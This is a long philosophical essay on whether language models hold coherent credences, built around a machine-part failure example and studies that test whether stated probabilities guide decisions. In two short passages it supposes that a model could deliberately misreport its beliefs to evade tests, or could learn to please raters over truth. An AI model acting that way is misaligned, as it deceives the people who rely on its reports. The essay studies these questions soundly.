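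Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984), that one person can be in several belief states at once, each with its own effects on behaviour. Andy Egan later argued that this fragmentation can be useful, because if one source of beliefs is unreliable, keeping its output separate stops its errors from spreading to the person's other beliefs.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo use a table to describe a fragmented mind, listing what information a person can use for each task. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree immediately that "dreamt" is one. They can use the information to check a word but not to find one, so it would be misleading to say simply that they have it or lack it.

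For the machine part, such a table might have one row for questions about failure overall, with a credence of 0.70, and another for questions about particular faults, with credences that imply 0.46 for failure overall. Both would be real beliefs of the model, each available for different questions. This also fits the finding by Filbry and colleagues that models contradict themselves less within a single conversation, where the fragments could merge as Lewis's did. But the model could also become more consistent by doing arithmetic on its earlier answers.

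A model's fragments would differ from Lewis's in that his correction lasted. Unless someone retrains the model or gives it a record of past conversations, each new conversation starts from the same state, and the contradiction returns.

A larger problem is that fragments are easy to invent. If every question can have its own fragment, the account fits any set of answers, and the table is just a list of what the model said. To explain anything, a fragment has to cover many questions, and the answers within it have to agree. A tester could check whether the answers to "Will the part fail?", "Will it survive?" and "Is failure more likely than not?" all fit a credence of 0.70. Qwen3.8-27B often failed a simpler version of this check because its first-token readout gave both a statement and its negation less than 0.5. Explaining this by fragmentation would require separate fragments for "the label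 applies" and "the label does not apply", which would keep little of Lewis's idea, so a faulty readout is the better explanation in this case.

### Four verdicts on the machine part

These accounts leave four possible verdicts, and most of them allow more than one.

The direct answer could be the belief, since it is the only one of the seven answers that is about failure itself. Believing some claims does not mean believing everything that follows from them. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry, for example, does not already believe every theorem. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) also define a model's credence in a claim using a direct question. They ask "Is it the case that…?" and calculate the credence from the token probabilities, much as a first-token readout does.

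A model may have answered a different question from the one the tester asked. If it considered only the most likely fault, a worn bearing, then 0.70 is its credence in failure given that fault, and a tester who treats 0.70 as its credence in failure overall is wrong about what it believes. DeepSeek V4-Pro seems to have got the batteries wrong by answering a different question in this way.

The model could instead believe its detailed answers, since they contain its reasons. Anyone defending the overall answer of 0.70 would have to cite the faults and their risks, and those numbers do not support it. When a person's overall impression conflicts with their detailed and considered view of the same matter, people commonly treat the impression as the mistake.

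But the details support a single overall belief only if the cases are divided in one way. If a tester divides them by the age of the part instead, the recomposed answer might be 0.60. The model would then have one belief about failure based on faults and another based on age, and it could have as many beliefs as there are ways to divide the question. The model also never gave 0.46 as an answer, since the tester calculated that number from its detailed answers.

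A third possibility is that the model has a single underlying credence, which both answers reflect inaccurately. The model would then have a belief despite the contradiction, but that belief might match neither answer. Similarly, two thermometers in the same room can disagree because of measurement error, and the room's true temperature may match neither reading.

Comparing the model's answers to instrument readings works only if we have a theory of the instruments. Physicists can correct a bad thermometer reading because they know what temperature is and how a thermometer responds to it. Psychologists' theories of distortion in people only partly fit the errors of current models. Without a better theory, any choice of an underlying value is arbitrary. For example, the midpoint of the two answers in log-odds is about 0.585, but none of the model's answers supports that number.

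Finally, the model may have no single belief about how likely failure is. The concept of belief is useful for describing how someone takes the world to be, and the seven answers together do not describe any one way the world could be. This view does not assume that the model has a hidden value or that one way of asking is better than the others.

Taken too strictly, it would also deny beliefs to anyone whose answers were slightly inconsistent. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers were usually very close in Potash's study, so it would be odd to conclude that the model had no view. Even the answers that were 24 points apart, 0.70 and 0.46, both imply a substantial chance of failure, though they disagree about whether failure is more likely than not. A model could therefore have a definite belief that failure is a substantial possibility but no belief about which outcome is more likely. If the seven answers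 are the only evidence, this version of the fourth verdict needs the fewest extra assumptions.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Looking inside the model could provide more evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief.

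Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about claims the model should know. Attributing beliefs to a model is partly meant to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. Similarly, an interpreter learning an unknown language would expect a speaker to be right about whether there are chairs in the room but not about quantum computing.

Coherence means that the representation approximately follows the rules of logic and probability, and gives the same credence to different wordings of one claim. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same method of reading the representation must also work for combinations such as "A and B". If different wordings gave very different credences, nobody could tell which one the model held.

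Uniformity means that one method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this mainly on practical grounds. If every subject needed its own method, researchers could not find out what a model believed about a new one. Without uniformity, a model could still track the truth subject by subject, but it would have no single representation of it.

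Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers could alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then started to recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence that the representation had been guiding its advice. Tests of how a model uses its probabilities can check for something similar from its outputs alone.

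None of the first three standards is enough without the others. A representation of what most Westerners believe would be accurate about many well-known facts and could be coherent, but it need not be what the model itself believes. Probes trained only for accuracy or only for coherence have failed for similar reasons.

When a tester recomposes the probability of failure from the model's fine-grained answers, the result coheres with those answers because the calculation guarantees it. This coherence counts as evidence of a belief only if the model itself represents or uses something close to 0.46.

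### Why the more accurate answer need not be the belief

The answer closer to the truth is not necessarily the one the model believes. Accuracy is a measure of how well an answer matches the world, not of the believer's state. If the true probability of failure were 0.46, that would not show that the model knew it all along and that the direct question failed to bring it out. Similarly, the average of a crowd's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, even though there may be nobody in the crowd who believes it.

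Treating the more accurate answer as the model's belief would also have strange consequences. Neither kind of answer was always more accurate in Potash's tests, so Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, would believe its details on some questions and its overall answer on others. Which one it believed would depend on the correct answer, even if the correct answer had no influence on anything inside the model. Mistaken beliefs would also be hard to recognise, because a tester would always attribute the better answer to the model and dismiss the worse one as a failure of expression.

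Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy to judge whether a whole representation is reliable on claims where the truth is clear and the model should know it. Their standard does not determine which answer the model believes when two answers disagree about one uncertain claim.

A more careful version of the inference is based on the model's performance. Suppose a model chose which parts to replace and did much better than it could have by relying on 0.70 for parts like this one. That would suggest that something closer to 0.46 was guiding its choices. The evidence would be what the model did, and accuracy would matter only because it helped explain the model's success.

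### Whether models have credences at all

All of this assumes that a model has credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine that assumption through three claims.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally. Researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about the world as well as in which token comes next, so the word cannot just be shorthand for token probabilities. They also want more than numbers that match real frequencies. Some warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without being honest about its own confidence, and this warning would make little sense if they thought the model had no confidence.

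Their metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Credences could explain how a model navigates a simulated room, but so could statistical patterns in text. Even activations that reveal whether a claim is true need not be credences, because in principle they could reflect desires that happened to match the truth.

Whether incoherence matters depends on what a credence is. Behaviourists treat credences as numbers that a theorist derives from someone's choices. Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, the person acts as if they had a single probability function. If the preferences break those rules, the theorem supplies no such function, so incoherence directly calls into question whether the person has credences. Mentalists treat credences as real mental states that help cause behaviour, and such states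 could conflict or be misreported. Keeling and Street argue that researchers must have the mentalist kind in mind, because the researchers rely on stated numbers, repeated answers and token probabilities instead of consistent choices. If so, incoherent answers would not show that a model lacks credences.

Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that the usual methods may not measure a model's credences even if it has them. One problem is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.84 at 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at 2. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so its credence presumably is too. A temperature of 1, the usual value in training, is the least arbitrary choice, but they see no established reason for the resulting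 frequencies to equal credences.

Another problem with first-token readouts is that they ignore words such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an opinion. If a model gives 70% probability to "yes" and 12% to "probably", it isn't obvious how to combine them into one credence.

Keeling and Street also argue that a stated number is unreliable because the model picks it partly by chance. This objection is less serious for models such as GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers barely changed when Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions. Repeatable numbers could still differ from the model's credences, but chance would not be the main reason.

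### When a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them. A toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it, so incoherence would not be a fault in a toaster as it is in a person.

Some theorists hold that a state is a belief because it is supposed to be true. Someone who isn't a chef makes a mistake by believing they are one, but not by imagining it. The states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, including false and contradictory text, so they are not beliefs. If developers then train the model to be truthful, truth can become the goal of its states, which makes them beliefs. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text selected for being true,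 might have the same effect.

A result by the philosopher James Joyce explains why credences should be coherent when the goal is truth. Suppose a model assigns 0.70 to "the part will fail" and 0.50 to "the part will not fail". The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better.

| Credences in failure and no failure | Score if the part fails | Score if it does not |
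|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whether or not the part fails. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. The model therefore has a reason to change its credences even before anyone knows whether the part will fail.

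On this view, incoherence makes a believer's credences faulty but doesn't rule out their existence. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave coherence out of their definition, so it doesn't require the credence in a claim and the credence in its negation to add up to 1. The model in the machine-part example could therefore have seven credences and be irrational for having them.

The view has limits. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that because human raters reward answers they think are true, a model may acquire the goal of agreeing with raters instead of truth. It can also be hard to tell whether an incoherent model has reasoned badly or has faithfully learned from contradictory text. Because the definition bases a model's credences on its answers, it does not work for a model that lies.

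Donald Davidson gave coherence a larger role. He argued that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs largely fit together, though a few may contradict each other. On that view, a sufficiently incoherent model would have no beliefs to judge, so Hofweber and colleagues' question about rationality would be irrelevant.

### Goldstein's argument from next-word prediction

Goldstein argues that the incoherence of language models follows from how they choose words. Goldstein assumes that a model's token probabilities are consistent with the meanings of sentences, so that its answers to related questions draw on the same possibilities. Goldstein also assumes that the model is unsure which probability to state. Suppose a model is asked about two faults that cannot occur together, and it is divided between three opinions.

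| Opinion | Weight | Worn bearing | Cracked housing | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each opinion is coherent. But if the model always states the most likely number, it follows the first opinion on each single fault and the other two on "either fault", where they agree. It will give 30% and 40% for the single faults but 30% for "either fault", which should be their sum. If it bought a bet on each fault at these prices and sold a bet on "either fault", with each bet paying $100, it would lose $40 whatever happened. Choosing each answer at random according to the weights would not solve the problem, because the model could still follow different opinions on different questions. A rational person with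 the same uncertainty would state the weighted averages, which are coherent.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that language models can be exploited through such bets, but that their violations of rationality respond to intervention. This supports Goldstein's claim that the problem is real. It does not settle whether the argument is right that no one could remove the problem completely.

The premise about uncertainty is the weakest part of the argument. A model that reasons in writing can work out the weighted average before it answers, and once it has written "the average is 46%", there may be only one likely number for it to give. Goldstein replies that training discourages extreme token probabilities and that a good predictor of text should stay uncertain about numbers, as it does about other words. But models can get close to coherence, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Potash's separate calls.

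Goldstein's example also suggests a test, which is to sample many answers according to their token probabilities and average them. In the example, the averages would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, and the contradiction would disappear. If the averaged answers were still incoherent, that would need another explanation, such as token probabilities that do not fit the meanings of the questions.

Goldstein also doubts that coherent credences inside a model would count as beliefs. In people, beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others. Goldstein argues that a language model just produces text according to how probable it is, so nothing inside it plays the role of a belief. This description fits a model that has only learned to predict text, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that after training with human feedback, token probabilities also reflect which answers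 earned a higher reward. Goldstein considers such training irrelevant because the model still selects its words from token probabilities. That conclusion seems hasty, because the model could still favour useful actions if training had made them probable.

The argument does not rule out coherence within a single conversation, where a model can see its earlier answers. Goldstein therefore suggests that a conversation might contain an agent with coherent beliefs even if the underlying model has none. For the machine part, no belief about failure would exist until a conversation produced one, and a different conversation could produce a different belief.

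### The comparison with people

People are incoherent too, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. In the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues, people committed the conjunction fallacy about three times as often as GPT-5 did, so any rate of this error that ruled out belief in GPT-5 would also rule it out in people.

Goldstein accepts that belief does not require perfect coherence, and suggests that being coherent as often as people are might be enough to count as belief in the everyday sense. GPT-5 met that standard on the election questions, although it could see some of its earlier answers. The standard is harder to apply in general because the error rate depends so much on the questions.

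But Goldstein also thinks the causes of errors matter. Psychologists explain many human errors as biases or noise that interfere with an underlying ability to reason well, so it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the person and blame the error on the interference. In a language model, Goldstein argues, the same process of selecting words produces both coherent and incoherent answers, and there is no separate ability for anything to interfere with.

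The evidence on whether models err as people do is mixed. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models tasks from cognitive psychology and found that the models were irrational in different ways from people. Zhu and Griffiths found a human-like pattern in the errors of four models. Both studies used models that are now old. Errors unlike people's would not show that a model lacks beliefs, just as an animal could have beliefs and still make mistakes that no person would.

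The comparison with people is also weaker because tests of coherence in language models record little besides numbers. A mechanic who puts the risk of failure at 0.70 and then gives details that imply 0.46 also does many other things that are evidence of what they believe, such as ordering a spare, warning a colleague or refusing to run the machine overnight. If all of these fit a high risk of failure, the inconsistent details look like a mistake in an otherwise clear belief. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but that it is still unclear whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs require.

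## Which answer the model acts on

A model's decisions could be evidence of what it believes, just as a person's are. One proposal is that a model's belief is whichever probability guides its choices, which is close to the standard that Herrmann and Levinstein call "use".

Suppose replacing the machine part costs $60 and an unexpected failure costs $100. If the probability of failure is 0.70, the model's direct answer, leaving the part in place has an expected cost of $70, so the model should replace it. If the probability is 0.46, the recomposed answer, the expected cost is $46, so the model should leave it. But a model that believes the 0.46 figure might still recommend replacement out of caution, so a tester seems to need to know the model's preferences to infer its belief from its choice.

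### Testing a stated probability against decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed tests that avoid this problem. The main one, an independence test, has four steps:

1. Describe a case, such as a patient, and ask the model for the probability of a medical condition.
2. In a separate conversation, describe the same patient and ask for a decision, which can be to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.
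3. Find out whether the patient actually had the condition.
4. Among patients with the same stated probability, check whether the model's decisions still help to predict who had the condition.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 machine parts a 0.70 probability of failure but recommends replacing only 100 of them. If 70 parts in each group would have failed, the recommendations give no information beyond the stated probability. If 90 of the parts it recommended replacing would have failed, and only 50 of the others, the recommendations contain information that the stated probability leaves out. The model would still be calibrated, because 140 of the 200 parts, or 70%, would have failed. But an agent that was exactly 70% confident that each part would fail could not have picked out the riskier ones.

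Yamin and colleagues prove that if the decisions add information to the stated probability, no agent in a broad class holds that probability as its belief, whatever its preferences. Agents in this class tend to choose actions with higher expected value, but may also act partly at random or favour a default. The proof assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and the outcome. Otherwise, a preference for replacing parts that have certain serial numbers could explain any pattern of decisions.

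A second test, for monotonicity, checks whether decisions move in the right direction as the model's stated probability of failure rises. With only two options, the model should never become less likely to replace a part as that probability rises. Deferring complicates the test because a model may defer most often in the middle of the range. The researchers therefore sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, from low to high, and tried to assign each action a weight so that the average weight rose from each group to the next.

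Suppose the weights are 0 for ruling out the condition, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If the model chooses these actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time in one group, the average is 0.25. If it chooses them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time in the next group, the average rises to 0.55.

Finally, a belief about an event should stay the same when only the task changes. To check this, the researchers asked for each probability again and told the model that they would score its answer by squared error. This check is limited because it compares two requests for a number rather than two kinds of decision.

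### Results on medical decisions

The table shows averages over four tasks, two based on records of heart disease and diabetes, and two on expert-built statistical models of fever and crying in children. The second column shows how much the error in predicting the true condition fell when the prediction used the model's decision as well as its stated probability. The third shows the smallest rise between neighbouring groups in the monotonicity test.

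| Model | Fall in prediction error | Smallest rise | Variation between repeats | Change when told of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.218 |

A statistical test rejected independence for all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. But the stated probabilities usually omitted only a modest amount of the information in the decisions. The intervals for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning include zero improvement. Llama's decisions were the most informative, especially on diabetes, where they reduced the prediction error by about 30%.

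Decisions clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations and in the wrong direction in one, Llama on fever. Llama was also the only model whose probabilities changed much more when it was told about the scoring than between repeats.

A model that fails the independence test may still have a single belief. Suppose its credences for two parts are 0.65 and 0.75, but random variation leads it to state 0.70 for both. Its decisions could still reflect the difference. The stated probability would then fail the test because it was a noisy report of the belief behind the decisions.

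Yamin and colleagues show that if a model's stated probabilities pass both the independence test and the monotonicity test, some agent in the class they consider could hold those beliefs and produce the same data. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove a report than to confirming it. A system that states random probabilities and takes unrelated random actions passes the independence test, because its actions carry no information. The tests also cannot rule out a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreports its beliefs.

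The tests also don't detect rescaling. A model that reported every credence p as 0.8p + 0.1 would pass both, because its reports would still rise with its credences and distinguish the same cases.

### Comparing the direct and recomposed answers

Yamin and colleagues also recomposed the probability of each condition from the model's answers about a withheld detail of the patient. The direct and recomposed answers usually differed by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily have small gaps between their direct and recomposed answers. But the researchers ran those tests only on the direct answers, so their results do not show which kind of answer guided the decisions.

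A proposed extension would test both the direct and the recomposed answers. A tester could collect several hundred inspection logs for parts whose later failures are on record. For each log, the model would give a direct answer, give the fine-grained answers and decide whether to replace the part, all in separate conversations. The tester would then run the independence test once with the direct answers and once with the recomposed ones. If the decisions added information to the direct answers but not to the recomposed ones, the recomposed answers would be more likely to reflect the beliefs behind the decisions.

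This comparison would favour whichever answer was more accurate. Once we know the true probability of failure given everything in the log, a decision based on the same log cannot improve our prediction of failure. The true probability would therefore pass the independence test even if it had no influence on the model, so the tester would also have to check which answer better predicted the model's decisions.

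Even then, because the tests are insensitive to scale, they could not show whether 0.70 or 0.46 was the right number for a particular part. A tester could investigate this by varying the replacement cost from $30 to $90 while keeping the failure cost at $100. A model that minimised expected cost would stop recommending replacement at about $70 if it relied on the direct answer, and at about $46 if it relied on the recomposed one.

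Caution could shift that point, so the experiment needs a control. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) includes medical prompts that give a model either the true probability or its own earlier estimate before it decides. A tester could supply 0.70 in some prompts and 0.46 in others, then see which choices matched those the model made without a number. But a model that reasons in writing might calculate a new probability while deciding and base its choice on that instead.

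### Choices that depart from stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.60 should bet on it if the market implies 0.45. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in more than half of cases.

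Lack of betting skill does not explain this for the stronger models. When the event was a fair coin toss, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models placed the best possible bets. The direction of the models' bets on real events also stayed about 85% to 90% consistent when the researchers changed the instructions about risk. Something other than the stated probability seems to have guided these bets.

The model may have based its bets on a different probability, because the betting prompt told it to form a new estimate and showed it the market odds, which are evidence about the event. But moving an estimate part of the way towards the market would not change which side to bet on. The prompt may also have influenced the bets, because the only worked example in the version that Pal and colleagues print is a bet on "yes". The coin-toss prompt had an example of a bet on each side, so that test would not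 have revealed such an influence.

Pal and colleagues also told models their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept them. If confidence guides this choice, a model should keep its confident answers more often. The researchers tested this with the rank correlation between a model's confidence and how often it kept its answer, where 1 is perfect agreement. With confidence read from token probabilities, the correlation averaged over four sets of questions was 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

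Whether Llama acted on its confidence depends on how confidence is measured. On one set of factual questions, the correlation was −0.89 using token probabilities but 0.64 using repeated sampling.

Some of the choices models make hardly respond to probability. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, an incorrect answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. If a model's confidence in its answer is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so it should answer only if c is at least λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

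The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the best choice for its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Answering only when its stated confidence justified the risk raised its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. A habit of answering explains the models' behavior more plausibly than beliefs that justified each answer, since a model would have to be at least 99% sure to justify answering at a penalty of 100.

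A probability that predicts a model's choices may not be the most accurate one available. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran asked models to answer questions and state their confidence, and later asked whether they wanted to submit or withdraw each answer. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. If belief is what guides choice, stated confidence is a better candidate for the model's belief here than the more accurate token probabilities.

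Changing a model's internal state gives more direct evidence of what guides it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes altering the activations of Gemma 3 27B to represent lower or higher confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. If researchers could find where a model represents the probability that a bearing is worn, they could similarly alter that representation and see whether the model's decision about replacing the bearing changed.

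But a model can have information and still fail to use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the open model gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a grid. In three of their examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction. Reasoning made its moves fit its apparent beliefs and preferences better, though probes read its position less accurately afterwards.

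### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

If belief is whatever guides choice, different choices about the same thing should point to the same belief. A 2026 experiment tested something similar with gambles, using 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each main pair of gambles had a safer one with a high chance of a small prize and a riskier one with a low chance of a large prize. In separate calls, the models chose between the two and set a selling price for each.

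With the main wording, the models' choices and prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. When the rankings differed, the models usually chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. This pattern accounted for 25.4 of the 30.7 percentage points at the highest settings.

People also show such preference reversals. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces research on them to a 1971 paper by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. One explanation is that choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price on them draws attention to the size of the prize.

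Random variation explains only part of the disagreement. If a model chose the safer gamble in 90% of calls but priced it higher in only 40%, choices and prices would disagree at least 50% of the time however a tester paired them. The same calculation gives a minimum disagreement of 27.1% at the highest reasoning settings. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was clearly better than the other.

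The prompts stated the chance of winning, so the models had no reason to disagree with themselves about it. But a tester could still infer contradictory probabilities from their behaviour. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $40, so both are worth $8 on average. If a model prices the second gamble at $12, it seems to put the chance of winning that gamble at 30%. If it chooses the first gamble over the second, it seems to put that chance at 20% or less.

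### Whether action selects a single belief

A model may act on different answers in different decisions, which is a serious objection to treating the answer it acts on as its belief. If it uses one probability to decide whether to replace a part and another to price insurance for that part, there is no special reason to call either one its belief. Choosing one kind of decision as the true measure would be as arbitrary as choosing one kind of question.

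The objection is weaker if one underlying degree of belief can explain different decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. Three questions were about how likely something was, such as a patient having kidney disease or a player secretly being the werewolf in the game Werewolf. The other 13 asked for decisions that depended on that likelihood. The researchers used some of the answers to estimate a single hidden number for each case, and used that number to predict the rest.

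For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The link was weaker in less capable models. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) similarly reports that two small models playing games with hidden information followed their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, while a third did not.

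Smolin and Wilder also phrase the same decision in different ways. An instruction to act if the probability is above one third, a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins two points for every point risked all imply the same threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. A single hidden number still helped predict the weaker models' answers in every version, so these models may have had one credence but acted on it differently in each version.

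These results support the idea that a model uses a single belief across many decisions, but none of the 16 questions split the event into cases. A model could therefore do well on this test and still give a direct answer of 0.70 and fine-grained answers that imply 0.46. In that case, the hidden number might match the direct answer only because every question resembled the direct question.

A defender of the proposal can reply that what a model believes depends on the task. The model might rely on 0.70 when deciding whether to replace the part, and on its separate credences about the faults when deciding what to repair. These credences would explain the model's decisions only if they also predicted new decisions of each kind.

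A model's credence may also vary within a task, depending on the reasoning it has just produced. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same reasoning. A probability from one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to a decision in another, even if the model acts on a definite credence each time.

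Some decisions also involve both kinds of task. A manager might ask whether to replace the whole part for $60 or only the bearing for $20, which depends on both the overall risk and the likelihood of each fault. If the model uses its overall answer of 0.70 to assess one option and its detailed answers to assess the other, it may recommend the wrong repair, even though each credence works well in its own task.

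## Whether a reconciled set of probabilities is the belief

A manager could replace a model's contradictory probabilities with a coherent set and base every decision on that set. There are standard methods for this, and some improve forecasts. If the original answers were flawed reports of one underlying opinion, the coherent set might also be the best description of what the model believes.

### The sure-loss argument

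Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and, in another conversation, gives its negation 0.6. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro's contradictory forecasts about the 2028 election, betting at these odds guarantees a loss. The model would pay $1.30 for two bets, one on the claim and one on its negation, and get back $1 from whichever bet won. If the two probabilities added to less than 1, the model would lose by selling both bets instead.

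Filbry and colleagues write the total payoff from any collection of bets as:

Π = Σ sⱼ (1ⱼ − qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the model's probability for claim j, and 1ⱼ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The stake sⱼ is positive if the model buys the bet and negative if it sells. A sure loss exists if some choice of stakes makes Π negative in every possible case.

The machine-part answers also allow a sure loss, although it takes more bets. A conditional probability serves as the price of a bet that the seller refunds if the condition turns out false. A tester could make these trades at the model's own prices:

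1. Sell the model a $1 bet on failure for $0.70.
2. Buy from the model a $1 bet on failure given each fault, for $0.70, $0.30 and $0.10. Two of the three prices come back as refunds.
3. Sell the model a bet that pays $0.40 if the housing is cracked and another that pays $0.60 if the inlet is blocked. At the model's probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, each costs $0.12.

If the part fails, the $1 the tester owes on the first bet cancels the $1 due from the second group. The remaining payments leave the tester $0.24 ahead for every fault. This equals the gap between the direct answer of 0.70 and the recomposed answer of 0.46.

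Doubling every stake would double the loss, so the size of the loss measures incoherence only if the stakes are limited. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces measures of this kind to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and 2003. Andrews and Sarkar used the largest guaranteed profit to measure the incoherence of models' forecasts about share returns, and found that irrelevant details in a prompt could raise that profit tenfold.

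The argument doesn't depend on anyone losing money, so it holds even if the model refuses to bet, as a person who noticed the conflict would. The two bets together are worth exactly $1, and the model's probabilities imply that they are worth $1.30. The argument shows that this valuation is wrong, but not which of the two prices is too high.

### Why some coherent set is always more accurate

A second argument for coherence, Joyce's theorem about credences, concerns accuracy instead of money. In 2009 Predd and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a broad family of proper scoring rules, and *Probability Contracts* (2026) describes their result as a classical justification for coherent forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually hold, as with the Brier score.

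For a claim and its negation, the proof can be drawn on a graph. The model's two answers are the point (0.7, 0.6). The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), a perfect forecast if the claim is true, to (0, 1), a perfect forecast if it is false. The Brier score is the squared distance from the model's point to whichever end turns out to be correct. The nearest point on the line is (0.55, 0.45), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each end by 0.045. The score therefore improves from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false.

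This improvement applies to the two answers together, and one of them may still become less accurate. If the true probability of the claim is 0.7, the first answer was exactly right and the correction moves it 0.15 away. The same happens to the second answer if the true probability is 0.4. In both cases, the sum of the squared errors halves.

Kato (2026) proves a related limit in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. A tester who knows no outcomes can sometimes use incoherence to prove that a model's calibration error, averaged over a set of linked questions, is at least a certain size, but cannot assign that error to a particular question without assumptions about the others. Kato calculated these minimum errors for four models, including Jev, and obtained values between 0.029 and 0.194 in seven tests.

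One of Kato's examples shows how a correction could do harm. An event A happens half the time. A model gives A a probability of 1 whenever it will happen and 0 whenever it won't, but always gives "not A" a probability of 0.5. Both kinds of answer are calibrated, although each pair adds up to 1.5 or 0.5. The equal correction would change the answers about A from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25. The total Brier score would improve, but the answers about A would no longer be calibrated, because events with a stated probability of 0.75 would happen every time.

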